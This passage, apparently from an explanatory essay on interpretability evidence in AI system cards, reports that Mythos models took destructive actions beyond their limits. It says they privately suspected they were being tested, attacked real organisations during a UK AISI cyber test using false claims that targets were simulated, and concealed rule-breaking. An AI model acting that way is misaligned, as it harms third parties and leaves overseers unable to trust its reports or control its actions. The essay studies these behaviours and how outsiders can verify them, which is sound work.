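Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents came from earlier internal versions.

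The best argument for this kind of monitoring is that a model's written reasoning can leave things out. Failure First's *Mythos System Card Analysis* reports that internal signs of rule-breaking or concealment regularly appeared when the written reasoning did not clearly show them. It also reports that analysis of the model's internals found evidence that it was privately considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

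The true figure could be quite different from 29%, depending on how accurate the methods are. Suppose they wrongly flag 10% of the transcripts in which the model has no such suspicion. If they catch 80% of the genuine cases, the true rate is about 27%. If they catch only half, it is about 48%.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about the next model, Claude Mythos 5, than it had about Mythos Preview's bug-fixing session, described earlier. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that internal analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

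The distinction matters in practice, even if people disagree about whether an active feature deserves the word "aware". Teaching a model a rule might help if it does not recognise that an action breaks the rule, but a model that recognises this and goes ahead anyway needs a different remedy.

A month later, researchers had a serious case involving Mythos 5 to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

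Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and then covers the other eight. AISI published its own study on the same day. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in simulation and studied the model's actions and explanations. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

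Features could help show whether the model believed its targets were simulated or was making an excuse. A feature for simulations would probably fire as soon as the model wrote the word "simulated", whatever it believed, so its activity *before* the model offered that explanation would be more informative.

### What outsiders can check

In 2024, anyone could compare a feature's label with its published examples, although those examples showed nothing about how Claude treated its users.

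The evidence in the later system cards is about Claude's own behaviour, so it is far more relevant to safety, but it is harder to verify. Checking the 29% figure would require the transcripts, the dictionary, the list of relevant features and the rule for counting a transcript. It would also require running the model and recording its internal activity, which outsiders cannot do without Anthropic's help because the company does not release Claude's weights.

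A label such as "strategic manipulation" therefore deserves the same caution as the 2024 labels. The model's behaviour in the leaked-answer episode supports the label in that case, but it doesn't show what else activates the feature.

Outsiders can check claims about behaviour more easily. AISI did not need a feature dictionary to rerun its test in simulation and see whether Mythos 5 attacked again. Other groups review the documents themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the reports were and did not test the models directly.

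Outsiders can also study open models. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* describes an independent test that used a public dictionary of features and an open model Anthropic had released for research on deception. The test compared replies in which the model concealed something with replies in which it confessed. Forty-three features differed between the two groups after a strict correction for testing many features at once, and the pattern appeared again in a separately released dataset.

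Some of these features seemed to result from the training in deception, while others reflected language patterns the base model already had. The difference also disappeared when the author averaged over whole conversations instead of only the model's replies. To check a claim that a concealment feature was active, an outsider would therefore also need to know which part of the conversation the researchers measured.
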